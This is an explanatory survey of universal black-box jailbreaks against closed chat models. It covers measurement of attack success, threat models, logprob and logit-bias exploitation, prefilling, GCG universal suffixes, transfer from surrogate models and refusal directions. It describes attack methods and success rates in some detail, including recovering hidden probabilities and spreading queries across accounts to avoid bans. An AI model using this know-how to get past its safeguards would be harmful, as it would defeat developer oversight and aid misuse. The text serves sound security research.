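# Universal black-box jailbreaks and learned attack generators against closed AI models

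## What is a universal black-box jailbreak?

A universal black-box jailbreak is an input pattern that gets an AI model to answer many different requests its developer meant it to refuse, and that an attacker can find or use without seeing inside the model. The term comes from security research on chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and companies now use it in public safety claims. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to take its model Claude Fable 5 offline over a reported way around the model's safeguards. In its reply, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic claimed that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model. Whether such a claim is true depends on what "universal" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

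### Refusal training and closed models

A chat model starts as a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text, and that text includes plenty of chemistry, microbiology and computer security. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. In refusal training, people or other AI models rate the network's replies, giving high ratings to refusals of harmful requests, and each round of training makes highly rated replies more likely. Developers also collect attacks that have worked and train the model to refuse them, which is called adversarial training.

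Safety training gives the model a tendency to refuse. The knowledge is still in the network, and there is no list of banned topics for software to check a request against. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the model learns both to be helpful and to refuse, that these goals are in tension, and that safety training may not cover every way of framing a request.

Companies also put safeguards around the model in addition to training it to refuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and replies during a conversation and block the ones they flag. It also describes a later analysis of patterns of misuse. An attacker who gets past the refusal training may still receive nothing because a classifier blocks the reply.

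A closed model is one that a company offers only through an app or a paid interface. Outsiders can't inspect its weights, the numbers the network learned in training. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), produced for the research organisation FAR.AI, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, all of them closed. Open models are easier to attack because anyone who has the weights can alter them to remove the guardrails. An attacker targeting a closed model has at least black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs, but nothing else.

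### Jailbreaks and judges

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model or its safeguards allow what the developer built them to refuse. The attacker may wrap the request in a story, disguise it in a code or another language, or work up to it over several innocent-looking turns. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats each of these attacks as a transformation that turns a plain harmful request into a new input. Its definition also covers changes to a system's settings, which matter less here. The model answers the new input, and a judge compares the reply with the original request and scores it one for success or zero for failure. The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model with a rubric.

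Studies calculate the attack success rate (ASR) in different ways. Some report the share of single attempts that succeed. Others report the share of requests for which at least one of several attempts succeeds. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) counts a request as a failure "at depth N" if at least one of N sampled replies meets the criterion. A paper can report "60% ASR" when 60% of single attempts succeed or when 60% of requests are broken after fifty attempts each, but the first is a much stronger result. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published rankings of attacks and models are based on comparisons between unlike measures such as these.

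### Three meanings of "universal"

A jailbreak is most commonly called universal when one attack works for many harmful questions without anyone rewriting it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about attacks he and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute develop, Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, and contrasts it with getting a model to say one toxic thing. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) uses a stricter definition, in which an attack is universal only if the attacker can insert any harmful request into a template by a simple procedure, with no further help from a person or an AI.

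"Universal" can also mean that an attack transfers across models, so the same attack works on many systems. This matters for closed models because an attacker can develop the attack on a surrogate, a model the attacker controls, and then send the finished text to the commercial service. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) call this a transfer attack in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*.

People also call a procedure "universal" if a person, program or trained model can use it to write a new attack for each request and the attack seldom fails, even though no single text works on every request. Huang and colleagues don't call such methods universal because they require repeated interaction with the target, a burden that a template avoids. They have a fair point about effort, since a template can be reused with almost no extra work while a procedure must be run again for each request.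 But a reliable procedure can get the target to comply with the same set of requests as a reliable template.

Their own attack shows how easily the meanings are confused. It uses one template but fills it with a new random cipher on every try. They reported that it succeeded on 86.3% of 320 test requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with up to 20 tries per request. Repeated tries more than doubled the single-try success rate on every model they attacked. The 86.3% is therefore the template's success rate over repeated tries, and no single input came close to it.

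Breadth and transfer are easy to write down as averages. Let *D* be a set of harmful requests, *a* an attack and *M* a model, and let *s*(*a*, *x*, *M*) be the probability that one reply from *M* to request *x*, after *a* has transformed it, counts as a success with a stated judge. The breadth of the attack on that model is

$$B(a, M) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s(a, x, M)$$

and its transfer over a set of models $\mathcal{M}$ is the average of that breadth:

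$$T(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}} B(a, M)$$

Both quantities run from 0 to 1, and the formulas don't define how high a score must be for an attack to count as universal, so researchers have to choose a threshold. With the same attacks and replies, a 20% threshold will produce many more universal jailbreaks than a 90% threshold. A report that found none therefore can't be interpreted unless it states its threshold. FAR.AI, for example, requires more than 75% in at least one area of harm.

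The sets also need to be stated. *D* should exclude the requests that the attacker used to develop the attack, or the average will measure how well the attack fits those requests. The requests in *D* should also differ from one another in substance. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular test set, ask for bomb-making instructions, so an attack that happens to work on that one request is counted as succeeding 24 times.

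Averaging over models can hide even more variation. Gupta and colleagues optimised attack texts on two open vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others from the same suite. A single text could succeed on every test request with one of those models and on none with another. There was some evidence that transfer was stronger between models that shared an underlying language model, so a researcher could raise *T* by filling the set with close relatives of the surrogate. For someone attacking a particular commercial service, the relevant measure is *B* on that service.

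### Two attacks with the same average

Even a carefully stated breadth leaves something out. Take two attacks that each average 50% on a set of requests. The patchy attack always works on half of the requests and never works on the rest. The coin-flip attack works half the time on every request. A test with one try per request gives both of them about 50%. An attacker who can try again sees a large difference:

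| Independent tries per request | Requests covered by the patchy attack | Requests covered by the coin-flip attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 50% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 50% | 99.9% |

The last figure is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 1,023 out of 1,024. If an attack has chance *s* of succeeding on a request, the probability that it succeeds at least once in *N* tries is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*. This probability rises more slowly as *s* increases, so for a given average *s*, coverage is highest when every request has the same chance and lowest when each chance is either 0 or 1. The coin-flip and patchy attacks are these two extremes, and real attacks lie between them.

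How evenly a jailbreak's success is spread across requests depends partly on how randomly the model picks its words. With no randomness, a model returns the same reply to the same input, so a fixed attack either always works or always fails on a given request. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful requests at different levels of randomness and estimated each request's chance of success. The average chance for a single try hardly moved except at the highest levels, but the spread of chances across requests changed greatly.

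Two assumptions favour the coin-flip attack in the table. The first is that the tries are independent, which they won't be if a classifier blocks a certain topic every time. The second is that the attacker can recognise the good reply among the ten. A chemist could do that, but a novice who needs the model because he lacks the knowledge may not be able to. Similarly, Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity gives a technique a lower score for added capability when only some of its many outputs work, since the attacker must supply the missing expertise.

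### Why breadth matters to an attacker

Suppose a harmful project requires the model to answer ten separate questions. With ten tries per question, the coin-flip attack gets all ten answers about 99% of the time. The patchy attack gets them only if all ten questions fall in the half it covers. If the questions are spread at random across the two halves, the chance of that is about 0.1%, and more tries don't raise it.

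Davies has this kind of attacker in mind when he defines universal jailbreaks in terms of harmful processes that require many interactions with the model. The draft severity scale makes breadth one of its four axes for the same reason. A single success may be of very little use to an attacker. The bypass that led to the Fable 5 shutdown got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested a range of other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and says that all of them could produce the same demonstration. The company was testing its own product, but the test bears on the right question, which is what the attacker gained over tools that were already available.

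The requests a jailbreak works on are not randomly distributed. An attack that works on every cyber request and no biology request would succeed on only part of a mixed test set, but it would cover everything a ransomware gang needs. This is why FAR.AI counts success separately for each area of harm. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, explains that these areas correspond to distinct groups of attackers. Hardly any attackers want help in every area, so an average across all of them would not show how useful a jailbreak is to a typical attacker.

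### Lenient judges and useless replies

All of these numbers depend on the judge, and the cheapest judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) still uses this method for its main measure. After setting aside blocks and errors from the provider, it accepts any reply of at least ten characters that contains none of 30 refusal phrases, even if the reply tells the attacker nothing. The rule is free and instant, which helps when there are about 215,000 replies to score, and the paper also reports results from a language-model judge.

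An earlier paper claimed a 43% success rate on GPT-4 just from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and illustrated it with the opening of a reply that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, read the replies to the end and found them mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then had five people rate 1,361 replies for harmfulness and compared automated judges with the median rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that matched refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking of the attacks was closer to the reverse of the human ranking than to the human ranking itself.

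Their own judge, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the reply is:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

with each rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It overstated success by only 0.01.

A newer comparison, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), supports this. One of the two data sets it used contains 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, none of which are refusals. People judged only 73 of them (22%) to be successful jailbreaks, but a judge that looks only for refusals would count all 330 as successes. Language-model judges did far better, though their results varied. Of the replies that the judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used test suite, marked as successes, people had labeled more than a third as failures.

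Useless replies may be getting rarer as models improve, though the evidence conflicts. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured how much worse a model does at a task once an attack has got it to comply. The loss reached 91% for some attacks, bore no clear relation to how often the attack succeeded, and was no smaller in more capable models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models and found that more capable models lost much less. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost 7.7%. The later result is probably more relevant to current systems, since most of the 28 attacks came from experienced testers working on deployed safeguards. However, it rests on multiple-choice questions, and in a preliminary trial on a longer task,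 a variant of Opus 4.6 lost 40%.

Allowing several tries per request increases the effect of a lenient judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of failed replies, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on about 40% of requests after ten tries at each.

A strict judge can undercount successes. FAR.AI's judge accepts a reply only if it complies, stays on the attacker's question and contains enough of the harmful content listed in a checklist. On 600 attempts labelled by people, it wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures but missed 23.6% of the true successes. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and be left out of a count that requires at least 75%.

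## What can an attacker of a commercial model see and do?

A success rate also depends on what the researchers let their attacker see and do. Security researchers specify this in a threat model, which describes the attacker that a test represents. For attacks on a commercial AI model, the threat model needs to cover the attacker's goal, their knowledge of the system, the feedback they get from it, the number of inputs they can send, and the consequences if the company catches them.

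### The five parts of the threat model

An attacker may want one exact sentence, such as a command that a connected program will carry out, or any useful answer to a harmful question. Exact sentences are much harder to get. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) tested attack texts that were optimised on one open model and sent to another. None of them produced the required sentence in any of the four pairs of models tested. Earlier texts of the same kind, which only had to make the model comply, had a 46% success rate against GPT-4.

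An attacker may know which model is answering, which safeguards surround it and what the interface allows. Whether a prompt works can depend on the model. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) wrote a template that worked on all 50 of their test requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and on none of them with GPT-4o. After they rewrote it for GPT-4o, it worked on 72% of the requests with that model.

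Feedback is whatever the attacker receives after each input, from the model's internal numbers to just a notice that the company has blocked the request.

The query budget is the number of inputs an attacker can send before money, time or a ban stops the attack. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) gave attacks of the same type equal budgets of between 5 and 80 queries per request, because queries cost money and risk detection. A larger budget can help even when the attacker sends plain harmful requests without a jailbreak. In their tests on Vicuna, an older open model, 58% of such requests succeeded within five tries and 98% within 80. On GPT-4o, the same increase in tries raised the success rate only from 7% to 11%.

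An attacker who is caught may lose a free account or face a criminal investigation. Suppose, for illustration, that each attack input carries a 1% chance of a ban. An attack that needs 20 inputs would finish on one account about 82% of the time. An attack that needs 2,000 inputs would have about a two-in-a-billion chance of finishing on one account, and would use up around 20 accounts. An attacker who learns little from each input is therefore more likely to be caught, because they have to send more inputs.

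### The ladder of feedback

An attacker who has the model's weights gets the most informative feedback, because they can compute gradients, which estimate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, uses gradients to shortlist promising changes, then tests them and keeps the best one. An attacker of a closed model has to run this search on a surrogate model, and the result may not work on the target. Hayase and colleagues report that texts developed on Vicuna had a 66% success rate on Google's Bard but only 2% on Claude.

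The next lower level of access is to token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some interfaces return the logarithms of a few of these probabilities, called logprobs, along with the text. An attacker can use them to judge how close the model came to complying. If a change to the input raises the chance of a compliant opening from 0.001% to 0.01%, the model will almost certainly still refuse, and the two refusals may look identical. But an attacker who can see the probabilities knows that the change helped and can build on it.

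Without probabilities, the attacker has only the text of the reply. That text can still show that the model misread a disguised request, stopped partway through an answer, or objected to a particular detail. Automated attacks such as PAIR and QROA need only this text.

The least informative feedback is a single signal that an input was allowed or blocked. If a fraction *q* of the attacker's inputs gets through, the average information in each signal, measured in bits, is

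$$h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

Seeing whether an input was blocked gives the attacker at most one bit of information, when half of all inputs get through. When one in a thousand gets through, this falls to about 0.011 bits, so the attacker needs almost 90 inputs to learn as much as one could provide at the maximum. A classifier that blocks nearly everything therefore reveals very little per input, but Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a later attack on classifiers, needs no other signal.

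Some classifiers return more than a yes or no. In early 2024, OpenAI's moderation service, which developers could use to check text for harmful content, returned a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. Hayase and colleagues used the scores to search for a short text that would stop the service from flagging whatever it was attached to. They developed it on 20 harmful texts, and when they tested it on 554 others, 99.2% went unflagged. About a third of the full set had gone unflagged without any attack, so the gain was smaller than 99.2% suggests, but still large. The search took 2,000 requests, each carrying up to 32 texts, and OpenAI didn't charge for them.

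Papers disagree about which attacks to call black-box. Hayase and colleagues include attacks that use probabilities or scores, since the attacker never sees the weights. Luo and Han restrict the term to attackers who see only text. "Grey-box" is a better name for access that includes probabilities, classifier scores or other inside information, because a company can stop providing that information and still sell the same service.

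### Two attacks that needed token probabilities

Hayase and colleagues wanted OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct to produce exact harmful sentences. They scored each candidate input *x* by how likely the model was to continue it with the target sentence, whose tokens are *y*₁ to *y*ₙ:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

One attack program made small changes to the input, used an open model to discard the unpromising ones, scored the rest with the target model, and kept the best.

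OpenAI's interface didn't provide this score directly. The company had stopped reporting probabilities for text that customers supplied in around September 2023. It reported only the five likeliest tokens at each step of the model's own reply, and the next word of a harmful sentence might not be among them. But customers could also add a bias *b* to any token to make it more likely. The researchers used this to push the token they cared about into the top five, read its inflated probability *p*_b, and worked back to the true one:

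$$p = \frac{p_b}{e^{b}(1 - p_b) + p_b}$$

A bias of 9.2 raises a token's probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 50%, and the formula recovers the original value. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses the same two features to work out a model's full set of token scores, which no production model known to its authors provided directly.

The attack produced 79.6% of 574 target sentences for at most 10 cents each, and the whole experiment cost $80 in fees. It relied on a good starting point. The initial input alone produced 28% of the sentences, and when the researchers started from random text instead, they succeeded on only 2 of 20.

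In March 2024, OpenAI changed the interface so that the bias no longer affected the probabilities it reported. Hayase and colleagues say this made their scoring method obsolete for OpenAI's models. As of May 2024, a slower method could still recover the numbers, but at a much higher cost.

The attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues still worked after that change because it needed less information. It tracks the probability that the response opens with a particular word signaling agreement. OpenAI still reported the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, which were usually enough. The researchers combined a hand-written template with random changes to a string at the end of the request, keeping each change that raised the probability. With GPT-4 Turbo, the template alone worked on 28% of requests, and adding the random search raised this to 96%. With GPT-4o, the search raised the success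 rate of a rewritten template from 72% to 100%. The researchers had also used the probabilities to guide the rewriting, so the 72% partly depended on them too.

Anthropic didn't report probabilities for its Claude models, so the researchers couldn't run the search on them. Instead, they tried texts they had developed on GPT-4. The success rate was between 96% and 100% on four Claude models, and 0% on Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. When they used prefilling, a feature that let customers write the beginning of Claude's reply, the success rate was 100% on every Claude model they tested, though they warn that about 20% of the successes the judge counted on Claude 2.1 were false.

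### What companies expose in 2026

Token probabilities have become harder to get from the newest closed models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for token probabilities unless they turn off the model's reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do allow it, so they may still return probabilities. An attacker could try to develop an attack on one of these models and transfer it to Astra.

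Anthropic lets developers call Claude through software written for OpenAI's models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this interface ignores requests for probabilities and token biases, and the response's probabilities field is always empty.

Google added log probabilities to Gemini, then removed them from newer models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the feature for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025. A developer later complained in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that it had stopped working overnight on two Gemini models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, and was told that it was intended and that Gemini 3.X models no longer return probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

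Attackers have also lost prefilling on some Claude models. Anthropic returns an error when a customer tries it on a model that doesn't support it. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for a third-party tool, lists Claude 4.6 and all later models as not supporting it. Recent Claude models also reject settings that would make their replies less random. This makes it harder to compare two versions of an attack, since one may do better by luck.

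Attackers of the newest models therefore mostly see only text replies and blocks. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) cautions that attacks based on probabilities may work less well under such conditions, and Luo and Han's results suggest how much less. They tested fixed texts from an attack they call Adaptive, which seems to be the one by Andriushchenko and colleagues, with 15 queries per request. The attack succeeded on 9% of requests with GPT-4o, compared with 7% for plain requests and 100% for the original search. The requests and judges differed between the two studies, so the missing search can't explain the whole drop. The fixed texts were more effective on Claude Sonnet 4, where they succeeded on 44% of requests, compared with 5% for plain ones.

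### What papers leave unstated

Many attack papers tacitly assume that the company never bans the attacker. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 search steps per run and up to ten runs per request, though one run was usually enough. OpenAI gave them credits through its programme for researchers, and Anthropic gave them free access for evaluation. A criminal would have to pay for access and send thousands of strange-looking requests without the company acting on them. OpenAI also asks developers to send a stable identifier for each user of their apps, which would help it trace misuse to one person behind a shared account.

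Attack success can also change between releases of a model, though papers tend to treat the target as fixed. Huang and colleagues ran Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an attack in which language models write and select the attempts, against an August 2024 release of GPT-4o. They got a 34% success rate, compared with the 94% an earlier paper had reported on an early release. They attributed the difference to stronger safety tuning. Results can vary even without an update. When Hayase and colleagues sent their successful inputs to GPT-3.5 a second time, about 90% worked again.

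The gap between research tests and commercial use is larger when researchers test the model without the classifiers around it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* warns developers that classifiers for cyber and biology misuse run while the model is writing, and that they can block a reply or pause it for several seconds while they review it. OpenAI adds that it keeps changing these safeguards. Simple filters may be enough to stop some of the older attacks, and Hayase and colleagues concede that a filter for improbable sequences of words would detect theirs.

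The table compares how five published attacks differ on these points. "None reported" means the paper doesn't mention a separate safeguard, though the company may have been running one.

| Attack and target | Feedback | Queries | Separate safeguard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG texts from an open model, sent to GPT-4o by Luo and Han | Gradients of the surrogate | Up to 15 per request | None reported | 15% of requests (7% for plain requests) |
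| Exact sentences from GPT-3.5, by Hayase and colleagues | Token probabilities | Up to $1 of queries per sentence | None reported | 86.0% at 20 cents each |
| Moderation service, by Hayase and colleagues | Classifier scores | 2,000 requests in total, up to 32 texts each | Yes, the classifier was the target | 99.2% of unseen texts unflagged |
| Random search on GPT-4o, by Andriushchenko and colleagues | Probabilities of the top 20 tokens | Up to 10,000 steps per run | None reported | 100% of 50 requests |
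| Random ciphers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by Huang and colleagues | Text replies | Up to 20 per request | None reported | 86.3% of 320 requests |

Only one attack in the table was tested against a classifier. The attacker could see the classifier's scores, and the classifier was not protecting a chat model that could produce a harmful answer. None of the five attacks had to get a harmful request past a safeguard that revealed only its decision and then get a useful reply from the model.

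The last common assumption is that the attacker can tell a good answer from a bad one, but a novice may not be able to. Hayase and colleagues avoided this problem because anyone can check whether a model has produced an exact sentence. Huang and colleagues needed people to confirm that each reply was practical, factually correct and specific. Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that even a reply with a perfect score from their judge may not help an attacker.

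### Three kinds of attacker

A user with little skill can copy an attack from the internet, and whether it works depends largely on its age. Luo and Han tested three well-known texts that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. With five tries per request, none succeeded on GPT-4o, and the best succeeded on 1% of requests with Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests succeeded more often, at 7% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4. A newer published attack, SeqBreak, succeeded on 98% of requests with GPT-4o and 60% with Claude Sonnet 4, with 36 tries per request. These were older models with reasoning turned off, and the figures probably overstate what the attack would achieve on a current service. An unskilled user can't repair a public attack once the company fixes the weakness, but until then a new one can give them most of what its inventor had.

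A skilled individual can notice that a template has stopped working and rewrite it, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did for GPT-4o. They also need little equipment. Hayase and colleagues ran their experiments on closed models over several days with a single graphics processor and $80 in fees. The number of accounts the attacker can lose and their knowledge of the harmful subject are more likely to limit them.

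A well-funded team can hire a chemist to check answers about chemistry, and it can spread its queries over many accounts to keep working if some are shut down. It can also afford to train its own models to write attacks. But using more accounts and queries leaves more evidence, and a company that compares behaviour across accounts may find a pattern that isn't visible in any single account.

A universal jailbreak makes these differences matter less. Finding one may take thousands of queries and a lot of skill, but using it may take only one query per question. A company that quickly bans suspicious accounts may therefore stop people from finding a jailbreak but not from using one they copied.

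### Why not use an open-weight model?

A serious attacker might instead download an open-weight model, remove its refusal training and ask it anything, without bans, classifiers or query limits. If that model is good enough for the task, a jailbreak of a closed model adds almost nothing to the danger.

Whether it is good enough depends on the capability gap between open and closed models, which was still considerable in September 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its Intelligence Index in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, the highest at the time. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* reported that the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which put it ahead of the other open-weight models it was compared with. The gap was about 12 points, or a fifth of Claude Opus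 5.5's score.

A general index can't show the size of the gap between open and closed models on a particular harmful task. An open model may write a phishing email as well as any closed one, but a difference of a few points on an index could determine whether a model can find a new weakness in well-defended software. The objection is therefore strong for phishing and weak for finding new weaknesses, and a jailbreak matters most where the closed model can do something that open models can't.

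The jailbreak may also reduce this advantage by lowering the model's performance. The comparison is rough because Zhu and colleagues used different benchmarks from the index. A loss of a third, as with Claude Haiku 4.5, would more than cancel a lead of a fifth. A loss of a tenth, slightly more than that of Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort, would leave about half the lead.

An attacker could do most of a project on an open model and send a closed model only the questions the open one can't answer. This would take far fewer queries to the commercial service than doing the whole project there, and would give the company less to notice.

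## Why does one attack work on many requests and many models?

An attacker who wants to send few queries to a closed model can use open models to search for a single text that works across requests and models. It is surprising that such texts exist, because a request about fraud and a request about nerve agents have few words in common, and two companies' models have different weights and often different vocabularies. Researchers had already seen something similar in image recognition. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) that a single, almost invisible change could make a network misclassify most natural images, and that the same change also worked on other networks.

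### Adding up the loss

Most of the research on language models concerns suffixes, which are short strings that an attacker adds to the end of a request. To search for one automatically, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used the probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing and restating the request, because a model that begins this way usually goes on to answer. For a request *x*, a suffix *s* and a model *M*, the loss is

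$$\ell_M(x, s) = -\log p_M(y_x \mid x, s)$$

where *y*ₓ is the agreeing opening for that request. The loss is zero when the opening is certain and grows as the opening becomes less likely. To make the suffix universal, the attacker looks for the one that minimises the total loss over a set of development requests $D_0$ and a set of surrogate models $\mathcal{M}_0$:

$$s^* = \arg\min_s \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_0} \sum_{x \in D_0} \ell_M(x, s)$$

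Suppose there are 25 requests and one surrogate. One change to the suffix lowers the loss on a single request by 3 and does not affect the others. A second change lowers the loss on every request by 0.2. The first reduces the total loss by 3 and the second by 5, so the search keeps the second.

The logarithm also favours suffixes that work on many requests. Once the agreeing opening has a 90% probability for some request, the loss on that request is only about 0.1, so further changes can't reduce it by more than that. At a probability of 0.1%, the loss is about 6.9. The largest gains therefore come from requests that the suffix doesn't yet cover.

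The search method, GCG, relies on gradients, and adding the gradients from different requests has a similar effect. Suppose each request's gradient has a part common to all requests and a part of its own, and that the separate parts point in unrelated directions. Adding 25 gradients makes the common part 25 times as large, but the separate parts partly cancel, so their total is only about five times as large as a single one.

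Summing the losses can't create a common part where none exists. If a model refused each topic by a separate mechanism, the best joint suffix might do badly on every topic. A feature common to the surrogates may also be missing from the target model. Two of the surrogates in the 2023 study were different sizes of Vicuna, so a suffix could lower their joint loss by exploiting a quirk of Vicuna that no commercial model had.

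### Results on the closed models of 2023

The method worked well on single open models. One suffix developed on 25 requests succeeded on 98 of 100 new requests with Vicuna-7B, and another succeeded on 84 of 100 with Llama-2-7B-Chat. On Llama-2, making a separate suffix for each request succeeded only 56% of the time, which is odd if a universal suffix gives up some effectiveness on each request in order to work on many.

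Zou and colleagues then developed suffixes on Vicuna alone, or on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model family, and sent them to closed models with 388 new requests.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One suffix from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
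| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's headline figures come from the last row, which counts a request as broken if any of four suffixes works. For Google's PaLM-2, the researchers also sampled eight replies and counted a success if any complied. The rates for one suffix better measure how universal a single suffix was, and all are below 50%.

The weak result on Claude 2 has several possible explanations. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations, and work on image recognition had shown that attacks transfer much better between a model and a copy trained on its outputs. Zou and colleagues therefore suspected that Vicuna's training had raised their success rates on OpenAI's models. They also suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface was blocking some requests. In a further test, suffixes from LLaMA models trained on Claude's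 outputs transferred better than suffixes from other surrogates. But the researchers averaged this result over several closed models, so it doesn't show whether a surrogate resembling Claude works better against Claude itself.

Longer searches could make transfer worse. In one run, the success rate on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, although the loss on the surrogates didn't rise. The researchers took this as a sign of overfitting. The search may first find features that many models share, and then make its last improvements by exploiting quirks of the surrogates.

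### Refusal as a shared feature

A universal suffix needs refusals of different requests to have something in common inside the model. As a model reads a text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, build on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that one direction in this space largely controls refusal. To find the direction, researchers subtract the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones:

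$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

Removing *v* from the activations makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. If refusing fraud requests and refusing weapons requests both depend on *v*, a suffix that pushes the activations away from *v* could work on either kind of request.

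Ball and colleagues looked for this pattern in four open models. They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each model, and tried every suffix on the 99 other requests. On three of the models, the size of the push away from *v* predicted success better than anything else they measured. With the other measures at their averages, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen 2.5 and about three on Llama 3.2. On Vicuna, the request mattered more than the push, and requests that activated *v* weakly were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix worked on both.

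This evidence is mostly correlational. A suffix might work for another reason and push activations away from *v* as a side effect. When the researchers rewarded suffixes for this push during the search, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at best, and stronger rewards lowered it below 1.4%.

Refusal also depends on more than one direction, at least in larger models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that removing one direction was enough to suppress refusal in small models, but Qwen3 8B complied with more than half of harmful requests only after at least three were removed. In *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025), removing several directions worked better than removing one on all eight models tested. On Llama-2-7B, it raised the success rate from 0% to 59%.

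For an attack to transfer between models, their refusal features must also correspond. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) mapped one model's refusal direction into a second model's activation space and removed it there. Across three pairs of models, this raised attack success similarly to removing the second model's own direction. In one pair, the success rate was 60%, compared with 27% for a random direction.

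### How universal suffixes capture attention

Through attention, each token's activations in a language model take in a weighted mix of information from earlier tokens. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied which of these transfers of information a suffix depends on. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes on Google's Gemma2-2B, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

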